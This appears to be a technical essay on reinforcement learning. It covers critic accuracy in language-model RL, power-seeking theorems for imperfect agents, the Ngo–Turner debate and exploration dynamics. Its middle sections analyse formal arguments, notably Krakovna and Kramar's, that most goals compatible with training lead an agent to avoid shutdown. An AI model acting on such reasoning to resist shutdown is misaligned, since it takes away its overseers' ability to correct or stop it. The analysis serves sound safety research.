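When an action appears in both good and bad answers, its positive and negative updates partly cancel, and the net update depends on how often the action leads to success. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) studies this effect in language models. It measures a token's value by comparing the results of many continuations with that token to those of many continuations with alternatives. When the model was trained repeatedly on one fixed batch with GRPO, the gap in value between the tokens that training had boosted and those it had suppressed grew with every update. GRPO can therefore credit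 tokens differently, even though it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

### How accurate are language-model critics?

These calculations assume an accurate critic, which real critics only approximate. Researchers can check a critic by stopping an answer partway, having the model finish it many times from that point, and counting how often it succeeds. The success rate estimates V^π directly, and researchers can measure it because a language model can restart from any piece of text.

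Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics, with 256 continuations from each reasoning step. They counted the critic's value as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured one. Its accuracy started low and rose to about 65% by the end of training. They also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training it did little better than chance. In the two-door example, this would be like a critic that can't rank Wait against Commit.

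The critic in that study didn't look undertrained by the usual test. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in rewards that its estimates account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. These results would make sense together if the critic mostly learned which problems were easy. A critic that gives high values to easy problems and low values to hard ones will predict rewards well, even if it gives every step of an answer the same value.

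In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly that. They froze a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained only the critic, and tested the critic on about 5,000 half-written answers to some 1,000 mathematics problems. Its average error was between 0.152 and 0.169, depending on λ and on whether it had already trained on the test data. Using the group's average reward for every token, as GRPO does, gave an error of 0.164, and the critic's estimates were nearly identical to those group averages. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so they were very noisy. Where the true chance of success is one half, even a perfect critic would show an error of about 0.09. But this noise can't explain why the critic's estimates stayed so close to the group averages.

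Li and colleagues call the problem *value flattening*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with PPO and estimated the chance of success at 20 points in each of 64 answers, sampling 128 to 256 continuations from every unfinished point. The chance of success often jumped or fell sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate hardly moved. The individual answers they plot are ones they chose for their large jumps. During training, the critic got better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones, but its estimates varied less and less within each answer. They found the same flattening in FrozenLake, a small grid game where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and it got worse as they enlarged the grid and kept the training the same.

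Li and colleagues begin their explanation with the critic's target. With λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the target is R for every token in an answer. The mean squared error over the answer then equals the squared error of the average estimate plus the variance of the estimates, so any variation within an answer adds to the loss. In a small problem this does no lasting harm, because the agent visits each state many times and the estimate that minimises the error is the average of the rewards that followed, which is V^π. A language model hardly ever writes the same long text twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar texts. Neighbouring texts, which differ by one token, push its estimates in nearly the same direction.

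Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested only whether the critic got the direction of changes in value right. At five checkpoints in the training of Qwen3-8B, they took eight answers to each of 64 prompts and measured the value at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point. The critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured value 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, the model correctly found the case sin²x = 0 but then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

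Part of this poor score is unavoidable. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, and the direction of a tiny change is mostly noise. But in a separate test with a frozen actor, Wang and colleagues kept only the changes that were larger than the noise, and the standard critic still scored 51.2%. Their redesigned critic, which builds up its estimate token by token, scored 53.9%.

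The studies by Li and by Wang share six authors, so they don't confirm each other independently. Their results for ordinary PPO also differ. Both groups trained Qwen3-8B, on different problems, and averaged its accuracy over the same seven mathematics tests. Wang and colleagues report 37.5% for ordinary PPO and 45.9% with their new critic, while Li and colleagues report 48.5% for ordinary PPO alone. How much a better critic helps seems to depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. The finding that critics are too flat within an answer is better supported, because Chen's group also found it in a study that shares no authors with the other two. All these measurements come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters on problems with checkable answers, and they may not carry over to the much larger models that companies train privately.

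### What a flat critic means for open options

Suppose the critic gives every point in an answer the same estimate c. Every TD error before the end is then zero and the final one is R − c, so a token k steps before the end gets an advantage of

λᵏ · (R − c)

With λ = 1, each token's advantage is R − c, and PPO behaves like GRPO with c in place of the group average. A step that keeps several methods open gains credit if the answers that contain it have an average reward above c. As in GRPO, this credit is noisy and depends on how well the current policy does after the step.

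With a smaller λ, early steps get almost none of the final signal. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps before the end gets 0.6% of it. A good critic would make up for this, because its estimate would rise as soon as the model reached a promising point, and the step that led there would get the credit. A flat critic's estimate doesn't rise, so a step that opens a useful option early in a long answer gets hardly any credit, even if the model goes on to use the option perfectly. This shortfall comes from the critic's error rather than the model's later mistakes.

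Training runs for long answers therefore often set λ at or very near 1. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token answer about 40% of the final signal. They got better results than with λ = 1 on a set of short reasoning puzzles, but ran each setting only twice.

Their Sudoku experiment shows how hard it is to value a state that leaves many choices open. The model filled in one cell per turn, and the critic had to estimate the chance of success from a partly filled grid. To do that well, it had to judge whether the grid could still be completed, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. Training went worse with the ordinary critic than with the group average. It went best when the critic also saw the solved grid, which the model never saw.

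A critic that is given the solution is still trained to predict the reward this model goes on to earn, not V*. A grid that can still be solved therefore has a low value if the model usually gets it wrong.

Researchers can also do without a learned estimate. VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, has the model finish the answer nine times from each reasoning step and uses the average reward as that step's value. Between 70 and 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the reference, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached ordinary PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took. A step that leaves several methods open then gets credit immediately, and the amount depends on how often the current model goes on to pick one that works.

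## Do the power-seeking theorems hold for agents that are not optimal?

The theorems partly hold for agents that are not optimal. An imperfect agent can also tend to keep its options open, but the only options that count are the ones it knows how to use, and the environment may offer many others.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems only for optimal policies. They note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the key conclusions to generalise. Researchers have since looked for a property weaker than optimality that a trained agent might have and that would still support the conclusions.

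### Suboptimal POWER

POWER scores a state by what the best policy could achieve from there. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that this can give odd results when applied to people. There is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

Their alternative replaces the best policy with a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about for that reward function. Suboptimal POWER is then

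POWER^pol_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[ V_R^pol(R)(s′, γ) ]

The average runs over reward functions R from the distribution D, over the actions that pol(R) takes in s, and over the next state s′. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER, because V*(s) − R(s) is γ times the expected optimal value of the next state.

The example starts at a junction with 10 to the power of ten billion actions. Half of them lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. The agent can't leave a final state.

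Suppose that each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and that γ = 1, so that only the reward of the final state matters. The largest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives these values:

| What the agent knows | Junction | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
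| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

For an agent that knows everything, the right-hand state is worth more (3/4 against 2/3) because it leads to three final states instead of two. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find three of the five final states, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions that lead to the others. For that agent, the right-hand state leads to only one final state, so the left-hand state is worth more (2/3 against 1/2).

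The agent doesn't need perfect knowledge for the right-hand state to be worth more than the left-hand one. Suppose that on the right it reaches the best of the three final states with probability k and otherwise ends up in the fifth. The right-hand state is then worth 1/2 + k/4, which is more than 2/3 when k is above 2/3. This is the same kind of threshold as the 0.6 in the two-door example.

In the top row of the table, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 in every state. So does any agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the reward function, because every state's reward averages 1/2 no matter how the agent divides its time among the states. A finished network with one fixed way of behaving therefore has the same suboptimal POWER everywhere, at least when the rewards are independent draws like these. For POWER to differ between states, pol has to return different policies for different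 reward functions. It could describe a training process that developers run afresh for each reward function, or a system that accepts a goal as an instruction.

### Responding to rewards instead of maximising them

The proof that it tends to be optimal to keep options open matches each reward function that favours the side with fewer options to one that favours the side with more. The proof uses optimality only to guarantee that swapping the rewards changes the agent's choice, so a weaker guarantee would be enough.

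Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a theorem of this kind in 2022. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restates it and builds on it. A decision procedure is *retargetable* from one set of actions, A₀, to another, A₁, if, whenever the rewards lead it to choose from A₀, some relabelling of those rewards would lead it to choose from A₁. If n different relabellings always do this, and no two of them ever produce the same reward function, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions lead to A₁ as to A₀. The procedure may choose badly, provided it is retargetable under these n relabellings.

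The agent that has missed the two rare actions satisfies the condition. It goes right only when the fifth final state has a higher reward than the first and the second, and exchanging the fifth state's reward with either of theirs would send it left. So n is 2, and the agent goes left for two thirds of reward functions. An optimal agent goes right for three fifths of them, because three of the five final states are on that side. Both agents tend to go where they have more options, but a forecaster who counted the final states in the environment would wrongly predict that the first agent tends to go right.

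Whether a real training process responds to rewards in this way is an empirical question. A process that produces much the same behaviour for most reward functions isn't retargetable, so the theorem makes no prediction about it.

### Ngo and Turner

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this kind of doubt with Turner in an online discussion of the theory. He thought that a highly intelligent agent that could already make long-term plans would probably develop strong instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, if it were trained on a random reward function. But a randomly initialised neural network trained the same way would probably "get stuck in a local optimum pretty quickly" and never form goals at all. Developers also choose the rewards during training, so they might be able to build capable agents that never learn to be ambitious on a large scale.

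Turner agreed that the path through training matters. Ngo went further, saying that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". For example, an optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have us born with unlimited knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do.

Turner replied at the time that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone who expects agents to behave well before they converge but not after needs a strong explanation. He conceded in a footnote that the convergence proofs cover only tabular methods, which keep a separate entry for each state and which nobody uses for serious applications. He also argued that optimal agents are the easier case and a sensible first step, as idealized models are in physics.

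Ngo answered that this could be the wrong kind of simplification. He called a table of the best action for every state "a cheat sheet" that resembles skill only in very simple cases. He also pointed out that one can predict things about imperfect agents without knowing the optimum. For example, he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wouldn't take over the world.

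Turner's best argument in the exchange doesn't require the agent to be optimal. He said he couldn't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if a person can see that most goals do better without shutdown, a much more capable agent can see it too. By the condition from the previous section, the argument holds as long as the agent's later mistakes lose less value than an optimal agent would lose by shutting down. When shutdown is much worse than the alternatives, it holds even for a moderately skilled agent.

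The argument does assume that the agent is pursuing the goal in question, and Ngo's last two objections targeted this assumption. He said that instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training to pursue whatever goals it has learned, which may look nothing like a random reward function. For instance, training might be very good at producing agents that follow rules and very bad at producing agents that plan. Turner accepted that this was important, but thought it limited the theory without making it misleading.

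He later added a note above his reply saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that "I was very wrong to disagree". He wrote that not listening had been a serious error and had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were relevant, but to "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning the network's own ranking of the outcomes it distinguishes when it plans.

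Turner had voiced a related doubt by September 2021, in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He described a maximiser as a system that considers the outcomes it could bring about, grades each one by a rule, and picks the best, and said that "humans and our goals are not necessarily very well modeled" in this way. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, on his website TurnTrout, he also distinguishes the probability that seeking power is optimal, which is all the theorems address, from the probability that an agent learns to seek it.

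### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar, both at DeepMind, tried to get from the first probability to the second. They assume that an agent learns some goal, which they model as a reward function, and that this goal is consistent with how the agent behaved in training. They don't assume that the goal is to maximize the training reward, an assumption Turner had argued against in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

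They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the training states are optimal. This set is large, because rewards in unvisited states can take any value without affecting what the agent did in training. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states turns one training-compatible goal into another.

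Krakovna and Kramar illustrate this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end.

The theorem covers an agent that arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. The shutdown state is also new to it, and rewards are never negative. Let u be the learned goal's reward for shutdown, which the agent collects once. Let v be the reward of a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let N be the discounted number of visits it can make there. The proof has two steps:

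- If shutting down is best, then u is at least v · N. When N is above 1, u must be larger than v.
- Exchange the two rewards. Returning to the other state now earns u · N, and shutting down earns v. Since u · N is larger than v, the agent avoids shutdown.

Each state with N above 1 provides one such exchange. If there are n such states, the retargetability theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown. This lower bound is 50% for one state and 90% for nine.

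The number of qualifying states depends on the discount. If the agent can stay put in a state that is d steps away, then N = γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). Such a state qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away with γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away with γ = 0.99. Agents that discount the future less therefore have more reasons to avoid shutdown.

The argument still uses optimality, but for the learned goal instead of the training reward. The agent has to pursue that goal competently in a place it has never been, and how competently depends on the model. If the agent reaches its target state and stays there with probability c, the two steps still work when c · N is above 1. For a state ten steps away with γ = 0.99, N is about 91, so a success rate of just over 1% would be enough.

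That low bar comes from counting the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, a final state gives its reward again at every step. With that convention and γ close to 1, an agent that succeeds half the time would avoid shutdown only if its target state had more than twice the reward of shutdown. It isn't obvious which convention suits a real agent's goals, since an agent may care about the single event of a task ending or about every moment it is out of the way afterwards.

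The hardest assumption to defend seems to be that training picks the goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. CoinRun is evidence against it. Almost every reward function in the set gives arbitrary rewards to the unseen levels, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually have headed for an arbitrary spot. The real agent ran to the end of the level, as it had in training. The example supports the claim that several goals can fit the same training data, but it also shows that networks extend familiar patterns to new situations.

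The same habit could make an agent more or less willing to shut down. If an agent had often stopped on request during training, its network might treat an unfamiliar kind of shutdown as another case of stopping on request. The reward its goal gave to the new shutdown state would then depend on the old shutdown states, and swapping it with another state's reward would no longer give an equally likely goal. Thorstad's objection that we learn little about an agent from relabelled versions of its values also applies here, although Krakovna and Kramar relabel only the unseen states.

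Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. But a deployed agent that receives an unexpected shutdown request can usually still reach many familiar states. They list both assumptions as simplifications and call for work that relaxes them. Their result is best read as a conditional claim that if an agent has a goal, and training hasn't settled how it values new states, then most ways of settling those values favour avoiding shutdown.

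### What changes if the network plans

A cached value can't guide an agent well in a situation where it has no experience, unless the network happens to generalise correctly. Planning can. An agent that plans uses a model of the world to work out where its actions would lead, and then picks the action with the best result. Let g be the reward function of its learned goal and p̂ its own estimate of the transition chances. Full planning computes

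V̂(s) = max_a ( g(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) )

This is the Bellman equation for V*, with the agent's goal replacing the training reward and its model replacing the real environment. Everything that follows from that equation also holds for V̂. An extra action never lowers V̂, and if the model has the right symmetries, keeping options open is best for most goals g.

Suppose an agent trained on the two doors, learned to open them at random, and now always commits. An accurate critic assigns the room a value of 0.5. The agent has also learned somewhere else, perhaps from text, that a light marks the right door, and it now plans. It works out, without using the critic's value, that it can wait, look at the light, open the lit door and earn 1. That is more than the 0.6 for committing, so it waits.

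The plan helps only if the agent carries it out. If the agent plans only at the start and then follows its old policy in the room, it will open a door at random and earn 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than it would have earned by committing. If it plans again in the room, it will open the lit door and earn 1. So V* is a good guide to an option's value when the agent can expect to plan again when it uses the option.

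Most planning is also partial. A program may look a few steps ahead and use a cached value for everything beyond. In the example of five rooms in a row, suppose the agent's trained habit picks the right door 80% of the time. If the agent plans through two rooms and uses a cached value for the other three, it estimates the value of waiting at 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and commits. If it plans through three rooms, its estimate is 0.8² = 0.64 and it waits. The first estimate is too low, since an agent that planned afresh in each room would open the right door every time. A critic trained on the returns of such a planning agent would learn this, provided the agent sometimes waited. The critic's estimates would still differ from the plan's only for options the agent rarely or never took in training, which in Krakovna and Kramar's new state means every option.

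Reading the theorems as claims about planning also answers part of Thorstad's criticism, because the network, rather than the modeller, then determines how the world is divided into states. If the network represents all the sheep-counting states of Dreamland as the same outcome, they count as one option. The rest of his criticism still applies, because nobody has shown that training gives equal weight to every assignment of rewards to the outcomes the network represents.

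### If the agent's goals may change

The planner's calculation, like Tarsney's theorem, assumes that whoever makes the later choice will want the same thing.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, many arguments about power-seeking lose a premise they rely on. The possibility of goal change also lowers the value of keeping options open. Suppose an agent with perfect skill has a probability c of losing interest in the reward before it enters the two-door room, and would then open a door at random. Judged by its present goal, waiting is worth 1 − c/2, so it should commit if c is above 0.8. If its new goal would lead it to open the unlit door every time, waiting is worth 1 − c, and it should commit if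 c is above 0.4.

Like an unskilled agent, an agent that expects its goals to change has to value its options by V^π, even if it plans perfectly. A later choice that serves a different goal reduces the return on its present goal just as much as a later mistake would.

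## How does exploration change the value of an open option?

An agent finds out what an action does by trying it, so most agents in training sometimes explore by taking actions that don't look best. In the simplest form, *ε-greedy* exploration, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest stored value. On-policy values include the results of these random actions, so exploration changes the value of an open option.

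### An extra option can lower on-policy value

Suppose the agent has learned to use the light and explores with ε = 0.1. In the two-door room it opens the lit door 95% of the time, because half of its random choices land on the lit door. V^π(room) is therefore 0.95, so waiting is still better than committing, which has a value of 0.6.

Now add a third door that costs the agent 13. An optimal agent never opens it, so V*(room) stays at 1. The exploring agent opens it once in 30 visits, and

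V^π(room) = 0.9 · 1 + (0.1/3) · (1 + 0 − 13) = 0.5

An accurate critic now assigns a higher value to Commit than to Wait, even though the agent opens the right door whenever it isn't exploring. The room with three doors is worth 1 − 5ε, so waiting is better only if ε is below 0.08.

The size of the drop follows a simple rule. Let m be the average value of the n actions that the agent already has. Under ε-greedy exploration, a state is worth (1 − ε) times the value of its best action plus ε · m. A new action with value x that isn't the best one changes this by

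ε · (x − m)/(n + 1)

A new action lowers the state's value whenever it is worse than the average of the old ones. Even the harmless third door, which gives 0.3, lowers the room's value from 0.95 to about 0.943, so this agent would give up a little reward to have it locked.

The proof that an extra action never lowers V* assumed that the agent could ignore the new action and carry on as before. An ε-greedy agent can't, because its random choices include every available action. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a construction that shows where the proof fails. It builds a second MDP in which each action is a ranking of the original actions. Choosing a ranking means taking the top-ranked action with a fixed high probability, the next one with a lower fixed probability, and so on. The optimal value of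 this second MDP equals the best value an exploring agent can achieve in the original. Two doors have two rankings and three doors have six, and under each of the six the agent sometimes opens the third door. Adding a door therefore replaces all the old choices in the second MDP instead of adding to them.

Their example has three states and γ = 0.9. Without exploration, the two actions in one state are worth 75.8 and 74.9. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the first action's value falls to 58.6 and the second's to 58.8. The order reverses because the first action leads to a state where a random choice can result in a low return.

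### Cliff walking

The standard demonstration is Sutton and Barto's cliff grid, where Q-learning learned the route along the edge and Sarsa learned a longer one further away. The grid is usually twelve squares wide and four high, with ten cliff squares between the start and the goal. The route along the edge takes 13 steps and the one along the top row takes 17.

An agent on the edge has a 1 in 40 chance per square of randomly stepping off, since a tenth of its actions are random and one random action in four points down. Over ten squares, it falls in about 22% of crossings. It has to start again after each fall, so it falls roughly 0.3 times per episode. Each fall has a penalty of 100, so the agent loses about 30 in reward per episode to save four steps. In Sutton and Barto's plot, Q-learning's reward per episode settles at roughly −50 and Sarsa's at roughly −25.

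The agent has the same options on the edge squares as on the squares above them, except for a safe step down, and it is closer to the goal. The optimal values depend only on the shorter distance, while Sarsa's values also reflect the fall, because the agent being evaluated sometimes steps off.

A later experiment on the same task, reproduced in McGill University's slides, averaged results over 50,000 runs of 100 episodes. Expected Sarsa, which averages over the possible next actions, earned more than both Sarsa and Q-learning at every learning rate. The experimenters think that Q-learning first finds a route that detours away from the cliff, then shortens it towards the edge. The shorter route would be better for an agent that never explores, but it lowers Q-learning's reward during training.

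Sarsa's cautious detour is right if the agent keeps exploring after training. But developers often switch exploration off when they deploy an agent, and then the path along the edge is safe and the stored values are out of date. Similarly, the three-door room is worth 0.5 to the agent during training and 1 after exploration is switched off.

### An option the agent avoids is one it learns slowly

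Exploration also determines how much practice the agent gets with an option. With w again the chance of waiting and q the chance of opening the lit door, and ignoring random exploration, the expected return is

J = w · q + (1 − w) · 0.6

Let a and b be the log-odds of waiting and of opening the lit door, so that w = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). Policy-gradient training changes a and b in proportion to their effect on J:

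∂J/∂a = w(1 − w) · (q − 0.6)

∂J/∂b = w · q(1 − q)

The gradient for the skill, ∂J/∂b, is proportional to w, so an agent that waits half as often learns to use the light half as fast. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows more generally that the gradient for an action is the share of time the agent spends in the state, times the action's probability, times its advantage. Actions in a state the agent rarely enters therefore get almost no gradient, however large their advantage.

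While q is below 0.6, training makes the agent wait less, which slows the learning that would make waiting worthwhile. Whether this loop can trap the agent depends on how far w falls before q reaches 0.6. Dividing one gradient by the other cancels the factor w:

da/db = (1 − w) · (q − 0.6) / (q(1 − q))

When w is small, 1 − w is close to 1, and the total fall in a depends only on where q started. If q starts at q₀, the fall is at most

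∫ (0.6 − q) / (q²(1 − q)²) dq, from q₀ to 0.6

This is finite for any q₀ above zero. The first row of the table is the case worked out earlier, with small, exact gradient steps from w = 0.1 and q = 0.5. The other rows start with less skill.

| Starting q | Largest possible fall in a | Lowest w | Updates until q = 0.6 (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 9.4% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9% | about 16 |
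| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.09% | about 350 |

An agent might start with q below 0.5 if, for example, the light marked the empty door earlier in training. Even so, q always rises and w never reaches zero, so in this problem learning with exact gradients can delay the agent's recovery but not prevent it.

The delay can become enormous when an option takes several steps to use. Suppose the agent faces the five rooms in a row, where one wrong door ends the episode with no reward, and starts with q = 0.5 in every room and w = 0.1. If it has to learn each room separately, w falls below one in a billion before waiting becomes the better choice. If what it learns in one room applies to all five, w falls only to about 0.2%. The agent is therefore most likely to neglect options that need a long run of correct choices, unless it can learn the skill elsewhere.

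Shared learning can also do harm. Suppose that a single parameter θ sets both the probability of waiting and the probability of opening the lit door. The expected return is then J = θ² + 0.6(1 − θ), which falls as θ goes from 0 to 0.3 and rises after that. An agent that starts with θ below 0.3 moves towards always committing and stays there, even with exact gradients, although θ = 1 would give a return of 1. A neural network shares parameters between situations in ways that nobody chose, so the guarantee for separate preferences doesn't apply to it.

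General theorems support much the same conclusion about the role of practice. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that exact gradient steps converge to an optimal policy when the agent has a separate preference for each action in each state, provided that training starts in every state with some positive probability. The paper's bounds on how fast ordinary gradient methods converge depend on the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of the time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. The paper also shows that no method of this kind can avoid this dependence. In the two-door problem, every episode begins at the start, so the room's starting probability is zero and the coefficient is infinite.

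Starting a tenth of the episodes inside the room would fix this. The signal for the skill would never drop below a tenth of its full strength, and an agent that starts with a q of 0.1 would reach 0.6 in less than a fortieth of the time.

Kakade found the same loop in a two-state problem in *A Natural Policy Gradient*. Staying in one state gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in the other gives 2, and moving between them gives nothing. The agent began by spending 80% of its time in the lower-reward state. Training made it more likely to stay in whichever state it was in, but it learned this faster in the lower-reward state, where it had more practice. The share of time it spent in the better state fell from 0.2 to as low as 10⁻⁷ before recovering, which Kakade calls "disastrous for sampling methods".

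His remedy is the *natural gradient*, which rescales the update so that it no longer depends on how often the agent visits a state. In his example, this cut the time to reach the optimal policy by a factor of about 10⁷. In the two-door problem, if w and q both start at 10%, w would fall only to 5% with exact natural gradients, compared with 0.09% with ordinary ones.

### Learning from samples

A real agent estimates the gradient from the episodes it experiences, so it gets no information about the room until it enters. An exact gradient accounts for what would happen there even if the agent rarely goes in. An agent with w = 0.09% enters the room about once in 1,150 episodes and has a 42% chance of not entering it in the next 1,000. At Kakade's 10⁻⁷, it would need about ten million steps to see the better state once.

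Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compared exact and sampled policy gradients on *bandits*, problems with a single state where the agent picks one of several actions. With exact gradients, the natural gradient converges much faster than the ordinary one. With samples drawn from the agent's own policy, the ordinary gradient still converges to the best action in probability, but the natural gradient has a positive chance of settling permanently on any of the actions. The natural gradient divides each sampled reward by the probability of the action. A rare action therefore causes a very large update when the agent finally takes it, and a common action can gain so much that the agent never tries the others again.

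They prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. A method that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which action is best, can be certain to reach the optimum, but only if its shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Their analysis assumes the favourable case of rewards without noise. The result matters for PPO because, as they point out, researchers often interpret PPO as a version of the natural gradient.

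In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a natural-gradient agent on a very easy problem, where one action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. They ran it 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended up on the worse action.

These runs used a baseline of −1. Training subtracts the baseline from the reward, and in actor-critic methods the critic supplies it. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless action scored 0 − (−1) = +1, so whichever action the agent took became more likely. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. Most work treats the baseline only as a way to reduce noise, because it cancels out in the average update, but here it determined whether the agent could get stuck. A baseline that was too high made the agent less likely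 to repeat the action it had just taken, which slowed learning but kept the agent trying both actions.

In the two-door problem, a critic that values the start too low would have a committal effect. If V(start) is 0.3 when the true value is 0.59, each Commit gets +0.3. An agent that waits in one episode out of ten commits nine times on average between waits, and each one makes it more likely to commit again. The agent may stop waiting before it has enough episodes for these effects to average out.

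Chung and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the policy being trained also chooses its data, which creates a "vicious cycle". They show that convergence returns if the agent samples every action with a large enough probability at each step. Mei and colleagues suggest training several agents and keeping the best. At the worst failure rate above, five independent runs would all get stuck about once in 2,000 attempts.

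It is less clear how often the ordinary gradient gets stuck. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that ordinary stochastic gradients converge globally on bandits with any learning rate, so large steps alone don't keep the agent stuck forever. But the proof assumes unlimited training and actions with fixed average rewards. The room's value changes as the agent's skill changes, and training runs end, so an agent that would learn to wait after ten billion episodes may still be committing when training stops.

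### When Sarsa reaches the optimal values

An on-policy method can still learn V* if the agent explores in the right way. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa's stored values converge to Q*, and its policy to an optimal one, under a condition they call *GLIE*, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It has two parts:

- The agent takes every action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often.
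- In the limit, the agent always takes the action with the highest stored value.

The proof compares Sarsa's update with Q-learning's. Sarsa's target equals the Q-learning target plus a correction:

γ · ( Q(s′,a′) − max_b Q(s′,b) )

The correction is zero when the next action a′ is the one with the highest stored value. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is how much lower the agent estimates the value of a′ to be than that of the best action. As exploration fades, the average correction shrinks to zero, and Sarsa reaches the same values as Q-learning. If exploration stopped too soon, the two rules would still agree, but both could settle on the wrong values because the agent would have stopped trying other actions.

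The schedule ε = c/n satisfies the condition, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. It fades slowly enough because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Under this schedule, an agent at the start that currently prefers Commit waits only when it explores and randomly picks Wait. With c close to 1, this happens about four times in the first 1,000 episodes and about seven times in the first million. The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually learn what the room is worth, but so few visits give it very little practice.

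With ε = 1/n², exploration fades too quickly. The expected number of exploratory waits is only about 0.8, even over an unlimited future, and there is a 36% chance that the agent never waits. It never corrects its low estimate of the room because it never goes there again.

If exploration never fades, Sarsa instead converges to the values of the best policy available to an agent that must keep exploring in the same way. With ε = 0.1 and the door that costs 13, that policy commits. Singh and colleagues proved the convergence for agents that choose among ranked actions with fixed probabilities, which includes ε-greedy with constant ε. They call this arrangement "somewhat self-contradictory" because the learning rate has to shrink to zero while exploration continues, so the agent eventually explores without being able to learn from what it finds.

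Both theorems require a separate stored value for every action in every state, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Restarting the two-door problem after each episode meets the last requirement. Singh and colleagues don't extend the results to neural networks or to targets computed over several steps, such as those PPO uses.

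### Bonuses for exploring

Random actions are a crude way to explore, so many methods reward exploration directly. How this reward affects the value of open options depends on whether the critic's target includes it and on what the agent has to do to receive it.

| Method | Does it change the critic's target? | What gains value | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions (ε-greedy) | Only through the agent's behaviour | Nothing; risky options lose value | While ε is above 0 |
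| Entropy term in PPO | No | Nothing directly | – |
| Entropy in soft actor-critic | Yes | States with many similarly good actions | While α is above 0 |
| Novelty bonus | Yes, if added to the reward | Rarely tried actions and the routes to them | Until they become familiar |
| Optimistic starting values | No, only the first estimates | Untried actions and the routes to them | Until the agent has tried them |

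*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and log K if it picks evenly among K actions (using natural logarithms). *Soft actor-critic*, or SAC, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds the entropy to the value itself:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ( Q^π(s,a) − α log π(a|s) )

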